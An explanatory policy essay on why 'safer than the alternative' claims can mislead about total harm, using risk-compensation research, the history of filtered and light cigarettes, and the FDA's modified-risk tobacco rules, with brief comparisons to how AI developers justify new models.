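# When "safer than the alternative" misleads about total risk: tobacco's record and the claims of AI developers

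## How a safer product can cause more harm

A relative risk claim is a statement that a product is safer than something else, for example that filtered cigarettes are safer than unfiltered ones, driverless taxis are safer than human drivers, or a new AI model is safer than the one before it. Such a claim can be true while total harm rises after the product goes on sale. More people may use the product because it is safer, users may take less care with it, or it may replace something even safer. Tobacco companies made claims like this for decades. In the United States, they now need an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to do so, and the FDA has to weigh the effects on users and non-users together. AI developers now defend their products with the same kind of argument.

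A relative risk claim states the ratio of one product's risk to another's. Absolute risk is the chance of harm from the product itself, per user or per use. A buyer who hears only that a product is "half as risky" cannot tell whether the risk fell from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 or from 2 in a million to 1 in a million.

### Safer than what?

The comparator is whatever the claim compares the product with, whether or not the seller names it. A smoker learns something useful from hearing that a nicotine pouch is safer than a cigarette. The pouch has the same absolute risk for a person who uses no nicotine, but it adds to that person's risk because the relevant comparator is using nothing.

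*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), lists four comparators that AI developers can use: a human doing the same task, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The last is the most contentious, because a developer can then use a rival's carelessness to excuse its own. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds over a stated comparator. Williams and colleagues think it is generally sensible to measure this. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can put a good number on their total probability, but a difference between two models is often measurable. Other industries make similar comparisons. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing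 state of the art.

The choice of baseline can still hide an increase in risk. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total, yet no single comparison looks alarming. Comparing each release with a fixed, earlier baseline would show the total increase.

### Total harm and uptake

Total harm is harm summed over everyone affected:

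total harm = users × uses per user × chance of harm per use × severity

*Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in the Institute of Medicine's 2001 report on less harmful tobacco products, takes nearly the same formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, whose version combines chance and severity into one term, harmfulness per use. A relative risk claim usually concerns only that term, but the number of users and how much each one uses change with it. The Institute of Medicine describes three ways lower harmfulness can add users: people start who would have stayed away, people continue who would have quit, and people who had quit relapse. Each user may also use more.

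Uptake is the growth in users or use that follows when a product becomes safer, or when people hear that it has. Suppose the chance of harm per use falls by a fraction f, with severity unchanged. If use grows by a factor g, total harm becomes (1 − f) × g times its old level, so it rises once g exceeds 1/(1 − f). If a product cuts risk per use by 80%, for example, fivefold use cancels the gain, and sixfold use raises total harm by 20%. If the product only halves the risk, doubling use cancels the gain.

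Sometimes a safer product cannot cause more total harm because there are too few potential new users. If a fifth of adults already use a product, the number of users cannot grow more than fivefold. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* (2005) gives a deliberately extreme example. If 20% of adults smoke, at full risk, the burden is 0.2. If every adult were instead addicted to inhaled nicotine at a tenth of the risk, the burden would be 0.1, or half as much.

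That ceiling limits the harm only from products that are already common. A product used by 1% of the population could gain a hundred times as many users, and a fiftyfold rise in use would cancel out a 98% cut in risk per use. Williams and colleagues expect accidents involving AI models, such as harmful health advice, to increase with the number of users.

### Complacency

Complacency means that users take less care with a product, or oversee it less closely, because they believe it is safer. It matters most when a person is supposed to catch the product's failures.

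Suppose an automated system fails in 2% of its jobs and a human reviewer catches 90% of the failures. Out of 10,000 jobs, 200 fail, the reviewer catches 180, and 20 get through. A new version fails in only 1% of jobs. The reviewer, who now sees fewer failures and has heard that the system is twice as reliable, checks less carefully and catches only 50%. Of the same 10,000 jobs, 100 now fail and 50 get through. The claim that the new version fails half as often is correct, but two and a half times as many failures get past the reviewer.

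If the failure rate halves, the share of failures that a reviewer misses can double before more failures get through. A reviewer who used to miss 10% can miss up to 20%, but one who used to miss 1% can miss only up to 2%, and that slip would be hard to notice. A reviewer who caught only half the failures could stop reviewing altogether without increasing the number that get through. Complacency is therefore most dangerous where reviewers used to catch nearly all the failures.

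### Substitution

Substitution occurs when one product or choice replaces another. It lowers harm if the new option is less harmful than the one it replaces, and raises harm if it is more harmful. The option it replaces may be using nothing at all.

Let r_old be the risk to someone who keeps using the old product, and r_new the risk to someone who uses the new one. Count the risk to a person who uses neither as zero. S people switch completely from old to new. I people start on the new product who would otherwise have used nothing. Q people would have quit the old product entirely but move to the new one instead. Then:

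change in total harm = (I + Q) · r_new − S · (r_old − r_new)

People who add the new product without giving up the old one do not count as switchers. At best they leave total risk unchanged, and if the two products' risks add up, they should be counted with the newcomers. If the new product carries a fraction x of the old one's risk, total risk stays the same when each switcher is matched by (1 − x)/x people who are either newcomers or would otherwise have quit.

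| Risk of new product, as share of old | Growth in use that cancels the gain | Newcomers or lost quitters who cancel one switcher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 20% | 5 times | 4 |
| 10% | 10 times | 9 |
| 5% | 20 times | 19 |
| 1% | 100 times | 99 |

The last two columns are one sum in different units: twentyfold use is the one switcher plus 19 other people.

Phillips (2009), in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*, uses this calculation to argue that smokeless tobacco and similar products cannot plausibly raise total harm. Phillips, an open advocate of such products, puts their risk at about 1% of smoking's, with 5% as a worst case. Even at 5%, if 1% of the population switched from smoking, another 19%, roughly a quarter of all non-users, would have to take up the product to cancel the benefit. *Relative Risk Perceptions between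 Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* (2019), a Norwegian study, cites a model in which 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to start using snus, a moist oral tobacco common in Scandinavia, to offset one smoker's switch. By the formula, that corresponds to a relative risk of about 4% to 7%, close to Phillips's worst case.

Phillips also questions how much the lost quitters should count. The formula treats them as people who would have quit at once, but most would have kept smoking for a while first. A smoker whom the habit will eventually kill smokes for about 18,000 days, and one of those days makes the death inevitable, so each further day has a 1 in 18,000 chance of being that day. Phillips puts such a smoker's chance of dying from the low-risk product, over the rest of their life, at about 1 in 600, which equals the risk from roughly a month of further smoking. Anyone who would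 have taken longer than that to quit does better by switching now. The one-month figure applies to smokers whom smoking would kill. Averaged over all smokers, Phillips's inputs give something nearer three months, which hardly changes the conclusion. A higher relative risk would change it, since at 10% of smoking's risk Phillips's own break-even is ten months.

All of this depends on x being small. If a product carries half the old risk, one new user adds as much harm as one switcher avoids. The benefit also depends on how many smokers switch. The introduction to the Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) quotes a remark that a virtually harmless cigarette smoked by 1% of the population would do less to reduce disease than a somewhat more harmful one used by 80% of smokers.

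### How people respond to safer products

The calculations show how large a response would cancel a safety gain. Whether people respond that strongly is an empirical question that economists have debated for half a century, mostly about cars. They call the response risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk when they have more protection.

The argument goes back to a 1975 study by the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and could find no benefit. The study's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's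 *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate." Peltzman and Strong explain in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the rules led to more accidents, but each was less harmful on average, so driver deaths stayed the same. Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says the current dispute is over how strongly people respond to safety measures in particular cases.

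Most later estimates of the offsetting effect are smaller than Peltzman's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers compensated somewhat, but that engineering gains "appear to swamp" the effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a sizeable but imprecisely estimated response. According to the Institute of Medicine, they still found that air bags cut deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Total harm can therefore fall while some of it shifts to people who never chose the product.

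Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because US states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), studied all the states from 1983 to 1997. They found no significant rise in deaths among people outside the car as belt use increased, which would be expected if belts made drivers careless. They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government assumed: raising use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, against an official estimate of 5,536.

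Newer work still finds a gap between expected and actual savings. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, compare two kinds of seat-belt study. Studies that rely on crash records or laboratory tests find that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies that count deaths across whole populations find a reduction of about 10%. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the two kinds of study measure slightly different quantities. Compensation doesn't explain the whole gap either, because careful drivers are also more likely to buckle up, which makes belts look more effective in crash records than they are. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust any safety figure that comes only from tests of the product.

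A few studies do find full offset. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and his colleagues concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to drive faster. But the sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safer Formula One cars left driver casualties unchanged, on average, between 1963 and 1973. That is easier to believe, since racing drivers have a professional incentive to use any added safety to go faster.

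The pattern is similar outside cars. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) describes compensation among mask wearers as "at best partial." The Institute of Medicine cites a review by MacCoun that likewise found that people generally take somewhat more risk, which reduces the gain in safety but doesn't eliminate it. The Institute also warned that nobody had yet established whether this holds for tobacco, where smokers of low-tar cigarettes can make up the missing nicotine by smoking more intensively.

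My default expectation from this record would be partial offset.

### The product and the claim

People respond to the risk they perceive, which depends partly on the product and partly on what they have heard about it. The Institute of Medicine quotes the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found no measurable change in behaviour when safety measures were largely invisible to the user. A stronger guard rail, for example, saves lives without making anyone drive faster, but drivers might speed up if it were advertised.

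A product and the claim that it is safer can have opposite effects on total harm. Suppose a new product carries 5% of the risk of smoking, and count the harm from one continuing smoker as 1. Without the claim, 1,000 smokers switch and 2,000 non-users start, so harm changes by 2,000 × 0.05 − 1,000 × 0.95, a fall of 850. The company then truthfully advertises the product as safer than cigarettes, and another 100 smokers switch and another 2,500 non-users start. The claim therefore adds 2,500 × 0.05 − 100 × 0.95, a rise of 30. The product still reduces harm by 820 overall, but the public would have been slightly better off without the advertisement. If the claim had persuaded 1,000 more smokers to switch instead of 100, with the same number of new non-users, it would have reduced harm by a further 825.

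A safety claim can also influence people who never use the product. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* (2009) reviews models of how circumcision, which lowers men's risk of infection, affects the wider population. In these models, the benefit to the population shrinks a little if only circumcised men and their partners respond by taking more risks, but substantially if all adults do, including uncircumcised men.

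Saying nothing also does harm. Phillips argues that many smokers keep smoking because health messages have led them to believe that no low-risk alternative exists. In the Norwegian snus study, people who had never smoked overestimated the danger of snus more than smokers did. Correcting that belief gives smokers a reason to switch, but it might also tempt some people who have never smoked to start using snus.

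## Filtered and "light" cigarettes

Between the 1950s and the late 1990s, the tar that a standard laboratory machine drew from the average American cigarette fell by more than 60%, while smokers' risk of lung cancer rose. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) gives the fullest account of why. Donna Shalala, then US health secretary, asked for the review in 1999, according to the institute's question-and-answer page on the report, also known as *Monograph 13*.

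Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers found that painting tobacco tar on mice produced tumours. Manufacturers responded with filters. Filter-tipped brands grew from 1.4% of US sales in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, *Illusion of filtration*, 2023). Brands with low tar readings followed, under names that included "light" and "ultra-light".

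### What the machine measured

The readings came from a test that followed a protocol of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. A machine took a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a fixed butt length. Tar is what remains of the smoke's particles after subtracting water and nicotine. Industry researchers had picked the machine's settings arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare the cigarettes of the day. Nearly all of those cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size, so it was reasonable to compare them using a single way of puffing.

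The machine reading became a poor measure of smokers' exposure when manufacturers made several changes to the cigarette that lowered the reading without limiting what a person could inhale. A machine that puffs once a minute takes fewer puffs from a faster-burning cigarette, and the last puffs are the strongest. In 12 best-selling Canadian brands, the number of puffs fell from 9.8 to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974, while tar fell from 22 mg to 19 mg. A longer paper wrap around the filter also made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco under the wrap that a smoker could still burn.

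The most important change was ventilation. Manufacturers cut rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end, where the smoking machine's holder did not cover them. Each puff drew in air as well as smoke. Across 32 US brands, the share of air in a standard puff ranged from 0% to 83%.

The tobacco itself changed much less. Brands with the lowest nicotine reading, 0.1 mg, contained 8.7 to 11.2 mg of nicotine per cigarette, compared with an average of 10.2 mg for American brands, so a smoker who wanted more than 0.1 mg could get it.

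### How smokers made up the difference

If a fraction d of each puff is air, a puff of volume V contains V × (1 − d) of smoke. To get as much smoke as an undiluted 35 ml puff contains, a smoker needs a puff of 35/(1 − d) ml. The National Cancer Institute gives these examples:

| Brand | Air in a standard puff | Puff needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Full Flavor | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
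| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Smokers already puffed more than the machine. Across 32 studies, they averaged 43 ml per puff and 34 seconds between puffs, or about 76 ml a minute, more than twice the machine's 35 ml. A Marlboro Light smoker could easily take the extra 10 ml and probably didn't notice doing so.

Nobody takes 206 ml puffs, but smokers of the most heavily ventilated brands could cover the ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes existed. On one cigarette with a reading of 4.4 mg of tar, blocking half the holes raised the reading by 60%, and blocking all of them nearly tripled it. Researchers disagree about how often smokers did this. Kozlowski and colleagues inspected tar stains on 135 discarded ultra-light filters and found signs of blocking on 58%. Industry scientists who tested 900 British smokers'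 filters for saliva put the figure at 15%, though their method could not detect blocking by dry fingers. The disagreement matters mainly for the lowest-tar brands. In a laboratory, covering the holes more than tripled smokers' carbon monoxide exposure from a Carlton but did not change it from a Marlboro Light.

Laboratory studies that told people to switch brands found varying degrees of compensation, but how much smoke people take in when they switch by choice matters more. Lynch and Benowitz (1987) measured cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in 197 smokers twice, six years apart. Between the measurements, 62 of them had moved to brands with lower nicotine readings, on average 0.68 mg instead of 1.09 mg, a fall of 38%. Their cotinine fell by about 20%, but they also smoked about 20% fewer cigarettes, so they took as much nicotine from each one as before. This was a small group, but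 a 13-year study of 599 men also found no difference in nicotine intake between those who had moved to lower-yield brands and those who had not. Smokers of the very lowest-tar brands may be an exception, since some studies found they had about 30% less cotinine, but few people bought those brands.

Smokers who chose lights offset essentially all of the safety gain per cigarette, while drivers in most of the car studies offset only part of it. The likely reason is that people smoke for nicotine, which lights would otherwise reduce, whereas a seat belt takes away nothing the driver wants. Conventional cigarettes deliver tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who restores the nicotine also restores the tar.

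### Designing for the test

Tobacco companies understood this early. In 1961 a Philip Morris research director wrote that smokers who switched to highly filtered cigarettes too often smoked more of them to get the same delivery. In 1975 the company recorded how Marlboro smokers puffed on Marlboro Lights, replayed those puffs on a machine, and found that the smokers had not reduced their smoke intake at all. A 1976 Brown & Williamson memo states that in most cases the smoker of a filter cigarette "was getting as much or more nicotine and tar" than from a regular one.

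The companies' engineers then used this knowledge to pursue "elasticity", meaning a cigarette that gave a low reading on the machine but a higher dose to anyone who puffed harder. A 1984 British American Tobacco document recommended designs that would let smokers obtain much more smoke, "irrespective of the ethics involved". The filter on Brown & Williamson's Barclay had fragile plastic air channels that a smoker's lips could crush or cover. Competitors complained to the FTC that the cigarette, rated at 1 mg of tar, delivered far more. The courts agreed that the FTC test could not properly rate it.

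The machine readings were accurate results from a test that did not resemble use, a problem that tests of AI models can share.

Participants at a 1968 industry research conference distinguished a "health reassurance" cigarette from one with "minimal biological activity". Companies had promising leads for the second kind, including filters that removed particular toxins and a palladium treatment that lowered carcinogens in the smoke. They never developed these into products with proven lower toxicity. The National Cancer Institute attributes this partly to the companies' public denial that cigarettes caused disease, which made it hard to advertise a new cigarette as less deadly. If so, light cigarettes also took the place of one that might really have been safer.

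### What happened to smokers' risk

The FTC's sales-weighted average tar reading fell 44%, from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. If tar readings had tracked exposure, lung cancer among smokers should have fallen noticeably.

The American Cancer Society followed smokers and non-smokers in two very large studies, one starting in 1959 and the other in 1982. Smokers in the later study used brands with much lower tar readings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for cigarettes per day and years of smoking. A 40-year study of British doctors also found a higher lung cancer risk among continuing smokers in its second half than in its first, while British tar readings were falling. Changes in how many people smoked were enough to explain national death rates, without assuming any benefit from cigarette design. Monograph 13 therefore concluded that half a century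 of design changes had not benefited public health.

The 2014 Surgeon General's report, the US government's 50-year review of smoking and health, found that between 1959 and 2010 smokers' risk of lung cancer rose tenfold for women and more than doubled for men, while the risk to people who had never smoked stayed the same, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. Much of the increase among women has little to do with cigarette design. In the 1960s, women who smoked were only 2.7 times as likely to die of lung cancer as women who had never smoked, and later generations of women started younger and smoked more per day, according to the American Cancer Society. The increase among men is better evidence of an effect of design, since men had taken up heavy smoking earlier.

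The Surgeon General's most specific finding is that changes in the design and composition of cigarettes since the 1950s raised smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, now the most common lung cancer. In 1950 there was roughly one adenocarcinoma for every 18 squamous cell carcinomas, the type once typical of smokers. By 1995 the ratio was about 1 to 1.3, according to *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes*. The Surgeon General judged the evidence "sufficient" to conclude that the changes had raised the risk, but not to say which changes were responsible. The evidence was only "suggestive" for ventilated filters and for higher levels of tobacco-specific nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Surgeon General's Report Shows…* quotes the report. A fact sheet from HHS, the US health department, is similarly cautious about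 ventilated filters.

### Evidence that filters helped

Some evidence does favor filtered and lower-tar cigarettes. Studies that compare smokers of different cigarettes at the same time have repeatedly found less lung cancer among filter smokers. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* (2012) combined such studies and put filter smokers' risk at 0.69 times that of people who smoked only plain cigarettes (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.78). The reduction was largest for squamous cell carcinoma (0.52). For adenocarcinoma it was smaller and could have been chance (0.84, interval 0.66 to 1.08). *Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk*, which compared 356 Japanese lung cancer patients with 162 other smokers, found a similar pattern overall but a higher risk of adenocarcinoma among men under 54 who had only ever smoked filters. *Declining lung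 cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* (2001) links that decline to lower tar yields.

The National Cancer Institute gives two reasons to distrust the comparisons between smokers. People who choose low-tar brands tend to worry more about their health, so they may later quit or cut down without the researchers knowing. Most studies also adjust for the number of cigarettes smoked per day, which can hide part of the harm. Suppose someone who smokes 20 regular cigarettes a day switches to lights and goes up to 25. The adjusted study compares this person with someone who smokes 25 regulars and was already the heavier smoker before the switch, so the lights look safer than they are.

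Filtered cigarettes also contained less tobacco. In the company data that Cummings and colleagues compiled, six filtered brands averaged 0.87 g of tobacco in 1960, compared with 0.98 g for three unfiltered ones. That difference of about 11% could explain some of the lower risk but seems too small to explain all of it.

The adenocarcinoma findings are less contradictory than they look. If manufacturers changed the tobacco in all cigarettes in a way that raised nitrosamines, all smokers would face a higher risk than smokers did in 1950. Comparing smokers of filtered and plain brands would not detect that increase.

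Lawton, Dowd and colleagues (2026), in *Why the mortality penalty of smoking is rising over time*, challenge the broader idea that smoking has become deadlier. They linked US health surveys from 1987 to 2013 with death records through 2018. The gap in five-year mortality between current smokers and people who had never smoked grew from 3.4 to 4.9 percentage points, but mostly because smokers as a group had become older. At any given age, the gap hardly changed. This is good reason for caution about claims that the risk from all causes has risen. It is weaker evidence about the main fall in tar, since the average reading was already down to 13.3 mg in 1987, and the study did not look at lung cancer separately. Even if the risk was stable, the product failed to lower it as buyers had expected.

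Early filters may well have reduced some lung cancers, especially squamous ones. The case that light cigarettes made smoking safer is much weaker, because their low tar readings depended heavily on ventilation. It is plausible but unproven that ventilation itself caused additional cancers.

### Did lights keep people smoking?

Monograph 13 concludes that the marketing of low-tar cigarettes "may promote initiation and impede cessation". Surveys show that many smokers switched because they were worried about their health or saw light cigarettes as a step towards quitting. Company documents show that manufacturers aimed these brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting. The word "may" is appropriate because neither the surveys nor the documents show how many of those smokers would otherwise have quit.

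Comparing quit rates between smokers of light and regular cigarettes cannot settle the question either, because people choose their own brands. Those who choose lights may already be keener to quit, so they could quit more often than other smokers even if lights kept some of them from quitting. The people in Lynch and Benowitz's study who switched to weaker brands and smoked a fifth fewer cigarettes may have been keener to quit in the first place. The bias can also run in the other direction if people turn to lights after failing to quit, since they are probably more addicted than average. Lights did not stop the long decline in smoking. Lawton and colleagues report that 52% of American men and 34% of women smoked in 1965, compared with 13% and 10% in 2022. The decline might have been faster without lights, but nobody can observe that directly.

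Whether lights raised or lowered total harm depends less on these numbers than one might expect. If lights are as dangerous as regular cigarettes, the substitution formula gives no benefit however many smokers switched, and everyone who moved to lights instead of quitting, or started smoking because of them, adds to the total.

The case for lights is only slightly better if we accept the 0.69 figure for filters and apply it to lights. The benefit from 100 switchers would then disappear if 45 other people smoked lights instead of quitting at once. The figure also covers only lung cancer, and government reviews that accepted a lower lung cancer risk found no matching reduction in heart disease or other lung disease.

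### Why health officials recommended lower tar

Many public health officials had recommended lower-tar cigarettes for good reasons. Tar caused tumours in animals, most smokers could not or would not quit, and less tar reaching the lungs should have meant less cancer. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that in 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that the lower the tar and nicotine in smoke, "the less harmful would be the effect". Early studies seemed to confirm this, finding lower cancer rates among filter smokers. *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis* (1970) predicted that smokers of the time should be less likely to develop lung cancer than smokers in 1950, unless they smoked more cigarettes.

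That condition shows scientists had considered compensation. They mostly looked for it in the number of cigarettes people smoked, which is easy to count, but much of it came from larger and more frequent puffs. Government reviews in 1981 and 1996 still concluded that switching probably reduced lung cancer risk somewhat for people who did not smoke more.

The National Cancer Institute calls the officials' original reasoning valid. But the officials wrongly treated a machine reading as a measure of what smokers inhaled, and they underestimated how far manufacturers could make the two differ. Philip Morris kept selling Marlboro Lights despite having its own test of them, which officials in the 1970s did not have.

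Monograph 13 also objected that the policy had shifted the burden of proof. Once officials had endorsed lower tar, critics seemed to have to prove that it did not help before anyone would withdraw the advice. The monograph put the burden back on whoever claims a benefit and called for evidence on both the dose smokers receive and its biological effects.

### The Kessler judgment and the ban on "light"

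The US government sued the major cigarette companies under racketeering law in 1999, and District Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in *United States v. Philip Morris* on August 17, 2006. In a passage of the opinion quoted by CNN Money (2006), Kessler found that the companies had misled smokers about these brands to keep them from quitting. That finding concerns the companies' intent and does not supply the missing estimate of how many smokers kept smoking as a result.

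Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words that implied a lower health risk, including "low tar", "light", "ultralight", "mild" and "natural", according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the companies also had to publish corrective statements on several subjects, including the lack of any significant health benefit from low-tar cigarettes. The statements also had to cover how the companies had manipulated cigarette design to optimise nicotine delivery, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

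On appeal, the companies argued that the labels were not meant to defraud and that the judgment conflicted with FTC policy, according to the trade publication CSP Daily News. The second argument had some force, since cigarette advertisements had carried tar figures for decades with the FTC's cooperation. But a company that follows an official test can still mislead its customers if it knows that the result does not apply to them. The appeals court upheld the relevant parts of the judgment in 2009, according to the legal database vLex. The corrective advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, and signs in about 200,000 shops followed in October 2023, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

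The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 prohibits "light", "mild", "low" and similar words on tobacco products unless the FDA has issued an order under the Act's modified-risk provision. The ban took effect in 2010. Manufacturers kept the cigarettes but changed the names, often to colours. Marlboro Lights, for example, became Marlboro Gold. Smokers could easily find their old brand under its new name, and the colours may have conveyed the same meaning as the banned words.

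The belief that these cigarettes are safer could survive even without pack colours, because air from the vents makes the smoke taste lighter and feel less harsh, even in a puff large enough to deliver a full dose. France introduced standardised packs in 2017, which removed many of the outward differences between brands, but *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* (2025) notes that ventilation affects how smoking feels and may itself suggest a lower risk. Cummings and colleagues say the belief that filters protect health is still prevalent.

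The 2009 Act also gave the FDA power over cigarette design. *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2017) reviewed the evidence to inform possible regulation of ventilation. Discussing the review, Shields told HemOnc Today (2017) that manufacturers were still putting ventilation holes in nearly all cigarettes.

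## The US rule on reduced-risk tobacco claims

The 2009 Tobacco Control Act banned the word "light" and stopped tobacco companies from telling customers that one product is safer than another until the FDA agrees. Congress had light cigarettes in mind. According to Pillard (2019), in *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration*, Congress found that many smokers wrongly thought such cigarettes caused fewer health problems, that this belief could weaken their motivation to quit, and that people misread comparative tobacco advertisements, even those with disclaimers.

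### What counts as a claim

The rule is section 911 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, also cited as 21 U.S.C. 387k. Its text, in the FDA's *Section 911 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, forbids anyone to sell a "modified risk tobacco product" without an FDA order. What puts a product in this category is mostly how the seller describes it. Any of these is enough:

- a label or advertisement stating or implying that the product is less harmful, or carries a lower risk of disease, than another tobacco product on sale
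- a statement or hint that it contains less of some substance, exposes the user to less of it, or is free of it
- the words "light", "mild" or "low", or anything similar
- any other message from the manufacturer that would reasonably lead consumers to believe one of these things

Smokeless tobacco may still call itself "smoke-free", and approved stop-smoking medicines fall under drug law instead.

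The second item covers accurate but incomplete statements. Pillard points out that an e-cigarette advertised as free of one chemical may contain others that are just as harmful, such as formaldehyde, while buyers conclude it is safer overall.

A separate provision, section 910, requires a company to show, before selling a new tobacco product, that its sale is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Section 911 sets a stricter standard for reduced-risk claims, so a company that fails to meet it can usually keep selling the product without the claim.

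### Risk orders and exposure orders

A risk order, under subsection (g)(1), permits a claim about harm or disease. The company must show that the product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm and disease among individual tobacco users. It must also show that the product will benefit the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco.

An exposure order under subsection (g)(2) permits only a claim about substances. Congress meant it for products whose effect on disease would take long-term studies to establish.

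| | Risk order | Exposure order |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted claim | Less harm or a lower risk of disease | Less of a substance, none of it, or less exposure to it |
| Individual users | The product will significantly reduce harm and disease | Later studies are reasonably likely to find a substantial reduction in illness or death |
| Exposure | No separate test | Substantially lower in actual use, with at most minimal increases in other harmful substances |
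| Population | The product will benefit public health | The order is expected to benefit public health |
| Maximum term | Set by the FDA for each order | Five years |

Light cigarettes would have failed even the weaker test, because it requires the maker to show lower exposure in smokers and not just on a smoking machine.

For both orders, subsection (h)(1) requires advertising to enable the public to understand the claim and its significance "in the context of total health". The FDA can also require a company to compare its product with something representative, such as the average of the three leading brands, and to print the size of the reduction beside the claim. A representative comparison would prevent the company from making its product look good by choosing an unusually dangerous rival.

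### The population standard

Subsection (g)(4) lists what the FDA must take into account:

- the product's relative health risks to individuals
- the likelihood that users who would otherwise have quit will switch to it
- the likelihood that non-users will start
- its risks and benefits compared with approved stop-smoking medicines
- comments and evidence from interested parties

Most of these factors correspond to terms in the substitution formula: the ratio of r_new to r_old, the lost quitters Q and the newcomers I. The medicines add another comparison, because some smokers who switch might otherwise have quit with a nicotine patch. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the FDA has to use its judgment in weighing the factors.

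The Act is also unclear about the baseline. The test in subsection (g)(1) is whether the product will benefit the population, which could mean a comparison with a world without the product. But most applicants can already sell the product, so an order only adds the claim. In the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Comments in Docket No. FDA-2025-N-0835 for Modified Risk Tobacco Product Applications* (2026), five health groups argue that the FDA must judge the effect of "selling the product with a particular claim", and should reject a claim that merely leaves public health no worse than the status quo.

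These readings can lead to opposite results. In the earlier example of a truthful advertisement, the product and its advertisement together reduced harm by 820, but the advertisement alone added 30. The advertisement would pass if the baseline were a world without the product and fail if the baseline were the product sold without the claim. The second baseline makes more sense when the product would stay on sale even if the claim were refused.

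### Time limits, surveillance and withdrawal

Every order expires after a period set by the FDA. The agency bases that period on how certain it is about the health risks, the pattern of youth use and the evidence that adults benefit, according to Chang (2026) in *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs*, the agency's review of ZYN nicotine pouches. While an order is in force, the company must study its effect on consumers' beliefs, behavior and health, and report the results every year.

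The FDA must withdraw an order if new evidence undermines it, if the company left out material information, or if the company fails to do the required studies. It must also withdraw an order if changes in the comparison product make the claim invalid. If ordinary cigarettes became much safer, for example, a company could lose the right to claim that its product is safer than cigarettes, even if its product had not changed.

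### General Snus

Swedish Match, which makes General Snus, was the first company to complete an application. It started the formal process in January 2011 and submitted about 1,000 pages of evidence with some 120,000 pages of supporting documents, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA puts off modified risk decision* (2016).

The company first asked to change the warnings that US law requires on smokeless tobacco. It wanted to remove one about gum disease and tooth loss and another about mouth cancer. It also wanted to replace the warning that snus is not a safe alternative to cigarettes with one stating that no tobacco product is safe but that snus presents "substantially lower risks to health".

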